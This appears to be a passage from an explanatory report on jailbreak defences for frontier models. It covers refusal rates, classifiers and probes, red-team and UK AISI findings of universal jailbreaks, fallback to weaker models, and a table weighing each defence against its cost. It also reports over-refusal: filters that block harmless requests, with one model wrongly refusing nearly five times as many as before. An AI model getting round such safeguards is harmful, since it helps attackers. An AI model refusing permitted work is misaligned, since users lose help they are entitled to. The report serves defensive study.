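Anthropic put Fable 5 back into service in July 2026 after adding a new classifier. According to a news summary on ThreatCluster, the classifier blocks over 99% of jailbreak attempts. That figure means little unless we know which attempts Anthropic counted. If they were mostly copies of a known jailbreak, the figure shows that the patch works against that jailbreak but is little evidence of how it would handle the next attack. Even if the classifier does block 99% of all attempts, 1% would still succeed, the same rate as in the account example.

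Patching works best against jailbreaks that many people copy. It works less well against an attacker model that can produce new ones, and UK AISI describes its own method as a general search rather than a single weakness to patch. Searching for new jailbreaks can also be cheap, as it was in *AUTORISE*. A developer that patches successful prompts one at a time will always be behind, so it has to block the wider family of prompts, which increases the risk of refusing legitimate requests.

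### How current frontier models fare

The two companies' designs have become quite similar. On Fable 5.1, a probe screens all traffic for cyber content and passes what it flags to a trained classifier. OpenAI uses fast topic classifiers, then a slower reasoning model that checks the content against written rules. For riskier uses, OpenAI also has activation classifiers that can pause an answer while a second check runs.

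Without any outside filters, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks and about 98% of biological ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0% and no more than 10.3%. The prompts came from attackers instructed to beat earlier models, so the comparison favours Astra. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, refused only about 73% of the biological prompts, so it depends more on its filters.

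SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested OpenAI's biological safeguards with the filters included. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. It therefore missed about half as many harmful requests but wrongly refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. All the requests concerned biology, so most users would notice a smaller change.

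Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards and were told which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. GPT-5.5 had done worse earlier in the year. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026) reports that experts at UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. UK AISI says it has broken every model it has tested over the past two years, though some now take much more time and skill.

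Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak of Fable 5.1 and calls jailbreaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". Critical is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, which rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new gets the lowest level, even if it completely overcomes the model's refusals. Fable 5.1 could therefore have many lesser jailbreaks without a critical one. The red-team study of Anthropic's models, which confirmed many harmful answers from Fable 5.1, may have found mostly lesser jailbreaks, or answers on subjects that the extra filters don't cover.

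When Fable's classifiers flag a request, most versions of the product pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. This means an honest user still gets an answer, but an attacker who believes they have jailbroken Fable may have jailbroken only Opus. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's apparent jailbreak of its own model, Fable 5, and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information.

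Anthropic gets this protection partly by blocking requests that it considers harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data in which fewer than 5% of Fable sessions switched to the weaker model. That upper limit is far above the 0.05% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Sonnet 4.5. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session contains many requests and Fable's filters cover more subjects, but they suggest that filters become more intrusive as the model behind them becomes more dangerous. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but still more than Claude Opus 5.

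The table puts these defences alongside those inside the model, for a model that the company hosts.

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Evidence | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding log-probabilities and prefilling | Steering and prefilling | Removes the access these attacks need; prompt attacks still work | Less control over the format of answers, and no confidence scores |
| Training the model on attacks | Jailbreaks and injections similar to those in training | Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks; a 4B attacker that trained against GPT-5.6 still beat it often | Some extra refusals |
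| Classifiers and probes | Prompts from people, searches or trained attackers, on the subjects covered | One high-risk break in 198,000 attempts; UK AISI later found universal jailbreaks of two deployed systems | 0.05% of requests refused on Sonnet 4.5; up to 5% of Fable 5 sessions moved to a weaker model |
| Monitoring across requests, with bans | Long searches, training on the target, divided tasks | UK AISI recommends it; tests on divided tasks had mixed results; new accounts and practice elsewhere weaken it | Stored data and wrongly suspended accounts |
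| Rate limits | Searches that need many queries | Indirect: UK AISI needed 660,000 and 800,000 queries, while trained attackers may need one | Delays for large workloads |
| Identity checks and trusted access | Repeated new accounts, and misuse of the riskiest abilities | Astra completed 2.4% of exploit demonstrations for ordinary users and 92% for vetted ones | Less privacy, and lost abilities for anyone without approval |
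| Rapid patching | Known jailbreaks and close variations | Old cyber jailbreaks produced no working exploits on Astra; new searches still found others | More false alarms when a patch is broad |
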